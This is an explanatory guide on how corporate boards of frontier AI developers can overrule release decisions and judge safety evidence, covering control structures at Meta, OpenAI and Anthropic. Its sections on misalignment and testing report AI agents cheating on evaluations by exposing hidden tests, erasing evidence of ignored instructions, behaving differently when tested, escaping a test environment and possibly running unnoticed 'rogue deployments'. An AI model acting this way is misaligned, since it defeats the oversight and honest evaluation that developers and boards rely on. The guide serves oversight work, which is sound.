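Directors who can dismiss the chief executive may still lose their own seats for doing so. Some companies have dual-class shares, a structure in which one class carries more votes per share than another. Suppose one person owns a fraction *s* of all the shares, each with *k* votes, and every other share has one vote. That person's fraction of the votes is:

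*v* = *ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*)

If a founder owns 12% of the shares with ten votes each, and all other shares carry one vote, the founder has 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.88), or about 58% of the votes. With *k* votes per share, the founder keeps a majority by owning more than 1 / (*k* + 1) of the shares, which is about 9% when *k* is ten.

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's controlling shareholder, meaning he has enough votes to elect or remove directors. Meta's *Schedule 14C*, a notice to shareholders, shows that seven holding companies connected to him changed Meta's certificate of incorporation on 20 October 2026 by signing a written consent, without a shareholder meeting or a vote by other shareholders. Their 315.8 million Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, gave them about 56.1% of the votes. The companies held about 11% of Meta's stock if nobody else owned Class B shares, and somewhat more if others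 did.

The change creates non-voting Class C shares, and Meta will give shareholders one for every share they own. A person with 12 of a company's 100 shares would have 24 of 200. If they sold the 12 new shares, they would own 6% of the company and still have 58% of the votes. Zuckerberg's agreement with Meta restricts when he can sell his Class C shares. A committee of independent directors unanimously recommended the plan. One of the board's reasons was that Meta could raise money and pay staff without diluting existing votes. Zuckerberg will therefore keep control even if Meta issues a lot of new stock to pay for AI.

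If most of Meta's directors voted to halt a release that Zuckerberg wanted, he would have to obey as chief executive. But he is also the controlling shareholder, and Delaware law generally lets a majority of votes remove directors who stand for election every year, so he could probably replace them by written consent. The new board could then approve the release.

A director who objects still has some influence. Their duty of loyalty is to the company, not the controlling shareholder. They can insist that the minutes record their reasons, and can resign publicly. Zuckerberg might accept a month's delay rather than explain to investors and regulators why he dismissed directors over a safety warning. But this influence depends on how much he minds the publicity.

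Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who do not run Alphabet day to day, own most of its ten-vote shares. Together they have historically held a majority of the votes, though neither has had one alone. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, has no comparable block. Alphabet's directors could therefore overrule or dismiss him and keep their seats, unless both founders took his side. Because Page and Brin sit on the board, a director can find out what they think before a vote. The ownership table in the latest proxy statement shows whether the founders still have a majority, which is calculated without Alphabet's non-voting shares.

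Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have one vote per share and no majority holder, so no single shareholder could reverse the board's decision to dismiss the chief executive. Staff and investors might still force a reversal, as they did at OpenAI.

### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI, and its directors had no duty to increase profits for investors. The six directors were chief executive Sam Altman, board chairman Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman at a meeting that Brockman did not attend (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). It also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned as the company's president the same day. Brockman later said that only one other executive, Mira Murati, had known in advance. The board made her interim chief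 executive, then replaced her two days later with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch.

By 18 November, sources were telling reporters that the board wanted Altman and Brockman back because of pressure from investors and employees. On 20 November Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, said it would hire both men to lead a new laboratory. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated the two men and resigned. Microsoft had assured the staff that it would have jobs for all of them. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only member who stayed from the old board. Altman rejoined the board later.

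People still dispute why the board dismissed Altman. The board said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, which made it harder for them to do their job. One source told reporters that he was dismissed because he and Brockman, who favoured commercialisation, had clashed with Sutskever and his allies, who favoured the non-profit mission. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review later found that the cause was a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety.

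The OpenAI case shows that a legal power to dismiss the chief executive is not enough if the staff won't work for a successor. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* notes that OpenAI's employees held equity in a company worth more than $80 billion. Microsoft's job offer meant they could leave without losing their livelihoods, so the board had to take their threat to quit seriously. Shareholders at an ordinary company might have needed months to replace the directors.

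The dismissal is weaker evidence about whether a board can stop a release. If the review was right, the directors were not trying to block a dangerous model. Employees would also probably accept a delayed product more readily than the loss of a popular leader. The board seems to have prepared badly, too. Directors considering a dismissal should have a successor ready and an explanation they can give staff on the first day, supported by evidence they are free to share.

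### OpenAI's safety committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the corporation but can appoint and remove all of its directors. OpenAI confirmed this arrangement in a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general.

The memorandum also strengthens the board-level Safety and Security Committee that OpenAI set up in 2024. The committee belongs to the foundation and can require changes to safety procedures or halt a release, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The power to halt such a release is valuable because management helps write the thresholds, and a new model may be dangerous in a way nobody had thought of when the thresholds were written.

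The main weakness is that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law, thinks the agreement is stronger than earlier proposals that would have left the non-profit mainly making grants. But she told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". However, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, can observe the commercial board's meetings but not vote.

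Management still makes the routine decisions. Under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can intervene, but if it does nothing, the release goes ahead. Its veto is useful only if members learn about a problem before the launch and are willing to act quickly. If each major release needed the committee's approval, members could withhold that approval when they were unsure or lacked information.

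OpenAI's 2026 pauses show that the company can stop its own work, but they don't show that the committee could make it stop if Altman objected.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic completed its stock market listing on 20 November 2026. The company and some existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of about $94 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The buyers got one vote per share, but they cannot outvote the founders and have no say over most of the board.

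Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes two special shares that divide control of the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, holds the Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, currently four of seven. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Neither share gives its holder any of the company's profits.

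The Class F share gives more durable control than Zuckerberg's ten-vote shares. Its holder always casts about 1.004 votes for every vote held by all other shareholders combined, however many new shares Anthropic issues. The seven founders each have one vote on how to use the share, so any four can decide, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Chief executive Dario Amodei would need three of the others. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that if the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders.

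The founders' control can end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the share without payment. The directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. The trust could still choose most of the directors.

The trust is supposed to have five members. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs it. The other members include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. CNA reported in October that the physicist Christopher Stubbs had joined. None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

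The trustees cannot dismiss Amodei themselves. The four directors they elect could outvote the other three to dismiss him, and the trust could replace a director who refused. This indirect process makes a sudden dismissal less likely than at OpenAI, but it also slows the trust's response to a chief executive who ignores a warning.

A vacancy can remove the trust's majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted that the trust had filled only three of its four seats as of 7 October 2026. The other three directors were the two Amodeis and one elected by investors. The rules at that time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so he could have decided a three-to-three split over a release. Anyone assessing Anthropic now should check whether the trust has filled the seat and whether the tie-break rule still applies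 after the listing.

Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can override the trust. If he is right, Anthropic has given a formal vote to much the same coalition that defeated OpenAI's board. Directors planning to oppose the founders would need to know exactly when employees can use that vote.

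### Who decides on a release at Anthropic

The prospectus is much clearer about who chooses the directors than about who decides whether to release a dangerous model. Stokel-Walker found no obvious answer to the second question. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told him he had not seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board.

The two members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. According to loops, the trust elected both of them, though in Liddell's case this is an inference. That gives the committee some independence from the founders, but an outsider can't tell from this whether the committee can stop a release or only discuss one.

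The trust advises leaders on major decisions about AI risk but does not run the company. Anthropic must also notify the trust before taking certain actions, and loops gives the example of transferring a sufficiently capable model. Selling access to a model does not transfer it to another organisation, so the trustees may have no right to advance notice of an ordinary release. Anthropic could settle the question by stating publicly whether management needs the committee's approval.

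### Whether special structures protect safety

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* makes a reasonable case for going beyond the ordinary public benefit corporation. Shareholders still elect the directors of such a corporation, so the directors have little incentive to put the public ahead of profit. Directors who answer to a trust with no financial stake can approve a costly delay without fearing that investors will vote them out. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the prospectus warns investors that the company may make decisions that conflict with their financial interests, so those who bought the stock had notice.

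However, protection from investors helps safety only if the people it protects care about safety. Zuckerberg's votes also protect him from investors, and Meta spent years resisting shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety before it agreed to a settlement worth billions. Anthropic's founders may well be more cautious, but they would keep their 50.1% even if they stopped being cautious. The main check on them would then be a trust whose first members they helped to choose. Frazier calls the reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

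After Altman's dismissal from OpenAI, Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. Brian Israel, its general counsel, told them it could not, TIME reports. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, was less sure. Discussing whether it might happen again, she told TheWrap, "Yes, I think we could" (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). Israel meant to reassure them, but his answer should slightly worry anyone who wants the board to be able to remove a reckless chief executive.

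Special governance structures probably help most in ordinary disagreements, such as whether to spend another month on testing. A chief executive has little reason to start a public fight over a month's delay, and employees are unlikely to resign over it. The structures are less dependable if the board wants to cancel the company's most valuable product or remove its leader, because founders, staff and investors would have billions of dollars at stake. Neither OpenAI's safety committee nor Anthropic's trust appears to have faced a public conflict of that kind since 2023.

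A board can improve its chances of overruling management by adopting an approval rule before any particular model is in dispute. Executives will accept the rule more easily if it doesn't threaten a launch they have already promised to customers. A controlling shareholder could still repeal the rule later, but other directors would know and could ask why.

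## Decide what directors need to understand about AI safety

A rule that releases need the board's approval achieves little if directors can't tell a good case for release from a bad one. They need to know how severe harm could come about, how strong the evidence is, and how to question a test result, but not how to train a model. Four subjects cover most of this: misuse, misalignment, theft of models, and AI that speeds up AI research. Directors should also learn where experts disagree, or they may take one side's view as fact.

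### Misuse

An AI model can help someone do harm by supplying skills they lack or doing work they don't have time to do. In a cyberattack, it can search software for flaws, write code to exploit them and carry out much of the intrusion. For a biological or chemical weapon, it can explain a method and suggest why an attempt failed, but someone still has to get the materials and do the laboratory work.

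The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. Underground marketplaces now sell ready-made AI tools that let less skilled people carry out attacks, according to a press release for the International AI Safety Report 2026 published by the news agency AAP. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs that report, argues in Transformer that models' ability to help hackers has grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block that help. He cites attacks in late 2025 in which a group allegedly sponsored by the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

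Defenders can use the same skills, so how much attackers gain overall is less clear. In *AI #190*, Mowshowitz describes a group that used ChatGPT to build a complete attack on the Chrome browser, then claimed a $250,000 reward for reporting it. The outcome depends on who makes such a discovery first and how quickly the software company responds.

The main dispute about biological weapons is how much knowledge helps an attacker. The International AI Safety Report emphasises that AI's scientific abilities have increased the threat. But it also finds substantial uncertainty about the real-world risk, the legal blog Inside Privacy notes, because making such a weapon is difficult in practice. A director who sees an alarming biology score should ask whether the model answered written questions or helped novices in a laboratory. The director should also ask how well people did with only a search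 engine, because the model adds little danger if they did nearly as well.

### Misalignment and loss of control

Developers train models partly by rewarding results that a grader marks as successful. If cheating fools the grader, the training rewards cheating. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on OpenAI's non-profit board, warns that such training could encourage AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) to undermine human control, seek resources and conceal their actions (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). In the worst case, people could no longer correct the agents or shut them down.

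The best independent evidence comes from METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models and takes no payment from their developers. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge (METR, *Progress Report March*, 2026).

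Directors should also hear the rest of that conclusion. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) reports that METR believed the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR also warned that this could change quickly. In one case, an OpenAI agent ignored an instruction to use particular software, then added code to erase the evidence.

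Researchers still disagree about whether such behaviour is an early sign of something worse. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported incidents. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because those models might have learned to evade monitoring. A director who hears that misbehaviour has fallen by half therefore needs to know how the company reduced it. For example, penalising a model during training for revealing bad intentions in its visible reasoning could teach it to hide them. The break-ins of 2026 showed that AI agents can also do damage outside the laboratory.

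### Theft of models

A developer's filters and monitoring of suspicious accounts work only while the model runs on servers the developer controls. Someone who copies the weights gets the model without those protections and can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. A hacker or an employee could steal the weights, and in principle a misaligned model could copy itself elsewhere.

There is little public evidence about the theft of model weights. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* says it seems entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies, but this is an opinion, not a documented case. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #190* that OpenAI caught an employee planting a physical bug. This is a reason to take insider threats seriously, but it doesn't show that anyone stole a model.

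Companies also differ in what they promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' published commitments against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, scored highest for describing the security its models need, although the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write G42's framework. Google DeepMind tied its requirements to security levels from the research organisation RAND. OpenAI scored lowest because it did not state how much security would be enough.

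Outsiders don't know whether any developer could keep out a well-funded government, or would notice if one got in. A company's statement that it has no evidence of theft is reassuring only if the company would probably have detected a theft. Directors should ask which attackers the defences are meant to stop and when someone last tried to break through them.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If a model helps researchers write code and run experiments, they finish the next model sooner, and it may help even more. If models eventually did the research alone, each generation could build a better one, a process called recursive self-improvement. The risk is that dangerous abilities appear before the company has tests and safeguards for them.

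The best evidence concerns Anthropic, which gave outsiders about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models' benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause this. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that figure uncertain. Working alone, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

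Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, list reasons why Anthropic's acceleration could be smaller than it looks. It might apply only to well-specified tasks, which software can grade. Anthropic might also have underestimated its earlier progress. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

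Anthropic staff with access to its best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Research could still be going only twice as fast. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, all the work together would take about half as long. Staff may also overestimate their gains. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

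Nobody knows how long the acceleration will last. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. At twice the old pace, a board committee that meets every three months has to catch up on what used to be six months of progress at each meeting.

### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose the safety team runs a test 300 times and the model never fails. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure is:

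(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With a failure rate of 1% and 300 runs, that is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. A model that fails once in a hundred uses would therefore still have about a one in twenty chance of a perfect record. Statisticians often use 5% as the cut-off, which gives a shortcut called the *rule of three*: after *n* runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is roughly −3.)

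If people use the model a million times a day, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 failures a day. This is an upper limit. The true number could be zero, and the test can't distinguish between the two. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the team would need about three million test runs without a failure.

The calculation assumes the runs are independent. If the team ran each of ten prompts 30 times, and the model responded to a given prompt in much the same way every time, the team effectively has ten results. The upper limit is then about 26%.

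The limit is also valid only if the scorer recognises every failure. If the scorer notices only half of them, the limit doubles to about 2%. The tests must also resemble real use. Attackers search for prompts that work rather than sending typical requests, and they try repeatedly. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, someone who makes a thousand independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

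The calculation is invalid if the model behaves differently when tested. Suppose a model recognises every test and behaves perfectly in it, but fails in 5% of real uses. It would pass 300 test runs, or three million, and then fail 50,000 times a day if used a million times a day. More tests of the same kind would only make the company more confident in the wrong failure rate.

According to the International AI Safety Report's press release, some models can already distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment. Directors should ask whether the testers looked for signs that the model recognised the test and changed its behaviour, and whether the results match what the company sees when it monitors real use.

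### Three scores for one model

METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a single number can depend on how it is measured. METR was measuring the model's *time horizon*, which is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

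Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. Sometimes it submitted draft answers containing code that exposed the hidden tests METR would use to mark its work. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, the estimate rose to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours (the upper bound is more than five working years). When METR counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours.

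Each method has some merit. If a company wants to know what work the model will do honestly, it should count cheating as failure. But this may understate the capability of a model that can find a hidden answer. Excluding the attempts avoids deciding how to count them, but it also removes all the data from several of the longest and most informative tasks.

METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment partly on long-term trends and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, so the most reassuring part of the outside assessment was not fully independent of the company.

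An executive could put "11 hours" on a slide to calm the board or "270 hours" to impress investors, and both numbers would be real. A director can uncover this choice by asking how the testers treated cheating and what the result would have been if they had treated it differently. The amount of cheating may matter more to the board than any of the three numbers.

### Thresholds and what "cannot rule out" means

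Most of the thresholds in safety frameworks require judgment. Stelling and colleagues found that eight of the 12 companies had few or no numerical thresholds. Many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining how much help to an attacker counts as meaningful. OpenAI was more specific about AI that improves itself. One of its thresholds is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

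A numerical threshold can still mislead when a company is close to it. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research less than twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement may have been accurate, but it would have given a director too little sense of how close the estimate was to two.

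When a company says it "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a threshold, it means its evidence isn't good enough to exclude the possibility, which may still be unlikely. The model may have passed every test the company has, so that only a harder one could find its limits, or the company may not have run the right test. Google DeepMind's warning level for misalignment uses this wording, so doubt alone can be enough to require a response. Directors should ask what evidence would remove the doubt, who is collecting it, and what safeguards will apply in the meantime.

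A threshold usually measures capability, while a decision to release a model should also depend on the risk left after safeguards. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. These judgments are consistent because a model can have a worrying ability without having caused much danger yet.

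An executive who says "the risk is low" could mean that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that safeguards will contain it. Suppose a model could guide a novice through most of the work of making a dangerous pathogen. The remaining risk may be small if filters block nearly every request for that help and thieves can't reach the model's weights. The same model is much riskier if the filters work only in English. If the executive's answer depends on safeguards, directors should expect the company to keep testing them after release.

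In late 2025, none of the 12 frameworks set a measurable target for those safeguards, such as the share of attacks allowed to get through. None stated an acceptable probability of severe harm either, though OpenAI defined such harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A board can ask management what probability it would accept, even if the company won't publish the figure. The answer will probably be a rough guess, but it will at least show whether directors and executives have similar risks in mind.

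### How to read a system card

Directors should first check which version of the model the company tested and whether its safeguards were on. A test with the safeguards off measures the model's capability, while a test with them on helps measure the remaining risk. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR both the final version and a "railfree" one, presumably with fewer restrictions. The model's system card should also state how much time, money and expertise the testers had.

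Directors also need to understand what a safety claim uses as its baseline. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes the launch safeguards as "our most robust yet". That compares them with OpenAI's earlier safeguards, not with what this model needs. If the model's abilities grew faster than its safeguards improved, the risk could be higher than before even though the safeguards are better.

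An outside test described in the card may also come with conditions. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about Sol. METR said it did not change its conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Even a candid safety report may not persuade the people who worked on it. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with major launches, resigned and wrote that companies building this technology "aren't being nearly careful enough". Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes Robinson's essay, which argues that better rules won't be enough without a change of culture. Before a major release, directors could ask the safety report's lead writer what they would have added and whether they would release the model.

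### Questions for six common claims

The claims in this table could all be true and still leave out what a director most needs to know.

| Claim | Question to ask | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| "The model passed all 300 tests." | How different were the tests from one another and from real use? | The number of distinct scenarios, the highest failure rate the results allow, and checks for changed behaviour under testing |
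| "It stayed below the threshold." | How close did it come, and how hard did the testers try? | The margin, the testers' time and tools, and any disagreement among them |
| "These are our strongest safeguards yet." | How often do skilled attackers get past them? | A success rate, the attackers' resources, and what a successful attack allows |
| "The model misbehaves half as often as the last one." | How do you know it isn't hiding more? | The training changes behind the fall, and tests of whether monitoring catches planted misbehaviour |
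| "Nobody has stolen our models." | Which attackers would you expect to detect? | The kinds of attacker the defences should stop, the date and result of the last simulated theft, and the number of people who can copy the weights |
| "AI has made our researchers much faster." | How did you measure that, and are safety checks keeping up? | Evidence beyond staff surveys, a range rather than one number, and the current gap between full safety assessments |

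An executive may not be able to answer on the spot. "We don't know, and it would take three weeks to find out" can be a good answer, provided the release can wait.

### How serious and how near the danger is

In September 2026, Christiano wrote of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI "in the very near term". He argues that AI may soon fully automate AI research, which could produce more algorithmic progress in six months than in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. If this led to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) before alignment methods had improved, he expects that people would permanently lose control and that most could die. Raj notes that the evidence for such a rapid takeoff remains uncertain.

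Someone could accept that AI is speeding up research and still reject that conclusion. The measured acceleration may not extend to messy work, and shortages of computing power or data could slow it. In its framework, the AI company Cohere left out the risk of models acting autonomously or copying themselves. It argued that studies of how likely this is used immature methods and often didn't explain clearly how the harm would happen. That criticism of the research is fair, but it doesn't show that the models are safe.

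Company leaders disagree as well. When Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express. Part of the dispute is about the risks of waiting. Mark Zuckerberg's argument that even a month's delay could lose the United States its lead would matter to someone who took AI's risks seriously but feared a Chinese lead more. Most of these people also have a financial interest, which is a reason to check their arguments but not to dismiss them. Nvidia sells more chips if developers keep expanding, and a slowdown could protect companies that are already ahead.

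Forecasters have recently underestimated how quickly AI research is accelerating. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. Mowshowitz considers the situation grim. He also cites the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and found near-complete automation of its research plausible by the end of 2027. Forecasters could now overreact to their earlier caution, and a trend measured over a few months may not continue.

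Directors should expect whoever briefs them to distinguish measurements from forecasts. The finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores grew 1.9 times as fast is a measurement with a margin of error, while full automation by 2027 is a forecast. A board doesn't have to agree on the forecast to make a decision. Two directors who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and 30% could both refuse to release a model if its testers can't tell whether it was behaving normally.

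## Teach the directors

Most boards would need some teaching before they could ask those questions and judge the answers. Nobody seems to have measured what directors of frontier developers know about severe AI risks, and the surveys people quote mostly cover companies that use AI rather than build it. There is even less evidence on how to teach directors about AI safety, so a board should test whether its own programme has worked.

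### What the surveys measured

The most quoted figure is that two-thirds of boards know too little about AI. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI* credits it to the accounting firm EY, while Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026) credits the consulting firm McKinsey. But McKinsey's *The AI reckoning* attributes it to a global survey of directors, and the number and wording match Deloitte's *Governance of AI*. Deloitte surveyed 695 people in 56 countries in early 2025, 84% of them directors and the rest executives. Two-thirds said their boards had "limited to no knowledge or experience" with AI, down from 79% in mid-2024. Only 8% of respondents came from the technology industry and 54% from organisations with less than $1 billion in revenue, so the figure is a poor guide to what directors know at Alphabet or Nvidia.

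The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) reports that 23% of 130 surveyed executives, mostly at US public companies, considered their board highly fluent in AI. This figure is often misreported, including by CLS Blue Sky Blog, as the share of directors who describe themselves as fluent. Executives may be more candid about a board than its members are, but they may also rate directors as more fluent when the directors agree with them.

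The consulting firm Protiviti and BoardProspects surveyed 772 directors and executives in late 2025 about how far their boards had integrated AI into their oversight. In Protiviti's *The Board's AI Moment* (2026), 26% of respondents said AI was on the agenda at every meeting, as did 55% of those in technology, media and telecommunications. Protiviti notes that some respondents may not have counted committee meetings. The question also didn't measure how well boards understand AI.

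The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) surveyed more than 200 public-company directors in 2025. Its *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* reports that more than 62% set aside time for the full board to discuss AI. People also cite NACD for the finding that 27% of boards have added AI to a committee charter, but NACD gives the full results only to members, so most readers can't check what question was asked. Axios reports another NACD finding, that only 17% had an AI education plan for directors.

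*The Board's Quarterly AI Question Set* (Sneider, 2026) reports that only 12% of Fortune 100 companies disclosed that their directors had received any AI education. EY's figures come from what these companies choose to disclose, so a company could teach its directors well without disclosing it, or describe an hour's talk as education.

Directors' opinions of their own knowledge are not much help either. In a survey of 625 executives and directors by the consulting firm BCG, 75% of the directors thought they knew at least as much about AI as their peers, but about 40% of the chief executives disagreed, according to BriefGlance's *CEOs Warn Boards Are Rushing AI Adoption, Revealing Strategic Divide*. However, 61% of the chief executives also said their boards were pushing for faster change, so some may have called their board uninformed because it wanted to move faster than they did.

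### What the standard material leaves out

Most guidance for directors covers the risks of using AI. Deloitte suggests that directors ask whether the company's strategy accounts for fairness and bias. McKinsey lists data privacy, cybersecurity, regulation and intellectual property for companies that put AI at the centre of their business. These are sensible topics for a bank or a retailer, but a director could learn all of them and still not know what a dangerous-capability evaluation is.

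An article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog comes closer. It begins with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model that could hack companies and had broken out of its own test environment, and advises boards to ask, "Are our defenses evolving as fast as AI-powered threats?" That is the right question for a company that such a model might attack. The developer's board also needs to ask why the test environment failed and whether anyone should be running the model at all.

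EqualAI, a nonprofit that teaches leaders about AI governance, has published an *AI Governance Playbook for Boards*. Two partners at the law firm WilmerHale advised on the playbook, and EqualAI's president, Miriam Vogel, discussed it on the firm's podcast. She named several difficulties she hears about from almost every board, starting with finding out where the company uses AI. Josh Geltzer, one of the two partners, raised the question of when a developer should release a new model, but said regulators and courts were still working out what responsible conduct means.

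General director courses probably have the same bias, because they must also suit directors of banks, hospitals and retailers. There seems to be no published comparison of how much time they spend on severe risks. A company secretary can check a course in ten minutes by searching its syllabus for dangerous-capability evaluations, misalignment, theft of model weights and safety cases. If none appears, the course may still be useful to a new director, but it shouldn't count as AI safety training.

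### Seven ways to teach a board

The hours given for each method are rough estimates for one director.

An induction briefing from management takes about two hours and is the quickest way for directors to learn which models the company is building, who tests them and who approves a release. However, executives usually describe procedures and leave out results. A director may learn that the company has a safety framework and a review council, but not whether either has ever delayed a launch.

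Courses take longer, from a day to a week or more, and some end with a certificate. They give directors a common vocabulary and let them compare experiences with people from other boards. EY's *What directors are saying about AI and board service* reports that a director at a meeting for Fortune 250 companies proposed AI certification for boards. A certificate shows that someone completed a course, which may have had little to do with frontier models. Colleagues may then defer to its holder on questions the course never covered. Investors EY interviewed mostly wanted to know how the whole board was building its knowledge.

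Guides take two or three hours to read and are a good source of questions, but a director may read out a question from one and accept any answer. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, Nora Denzel, the lead independent director of the chip company AMD, uses the term "vibe governance" for boards that feel reassured because the company has a policy, a framework and some training. In Protiviti's survey, 55% of board respondents said their boards were already learning about AI through independent study, more than named any other method. If directors each choose their own reading, they may learn different things.

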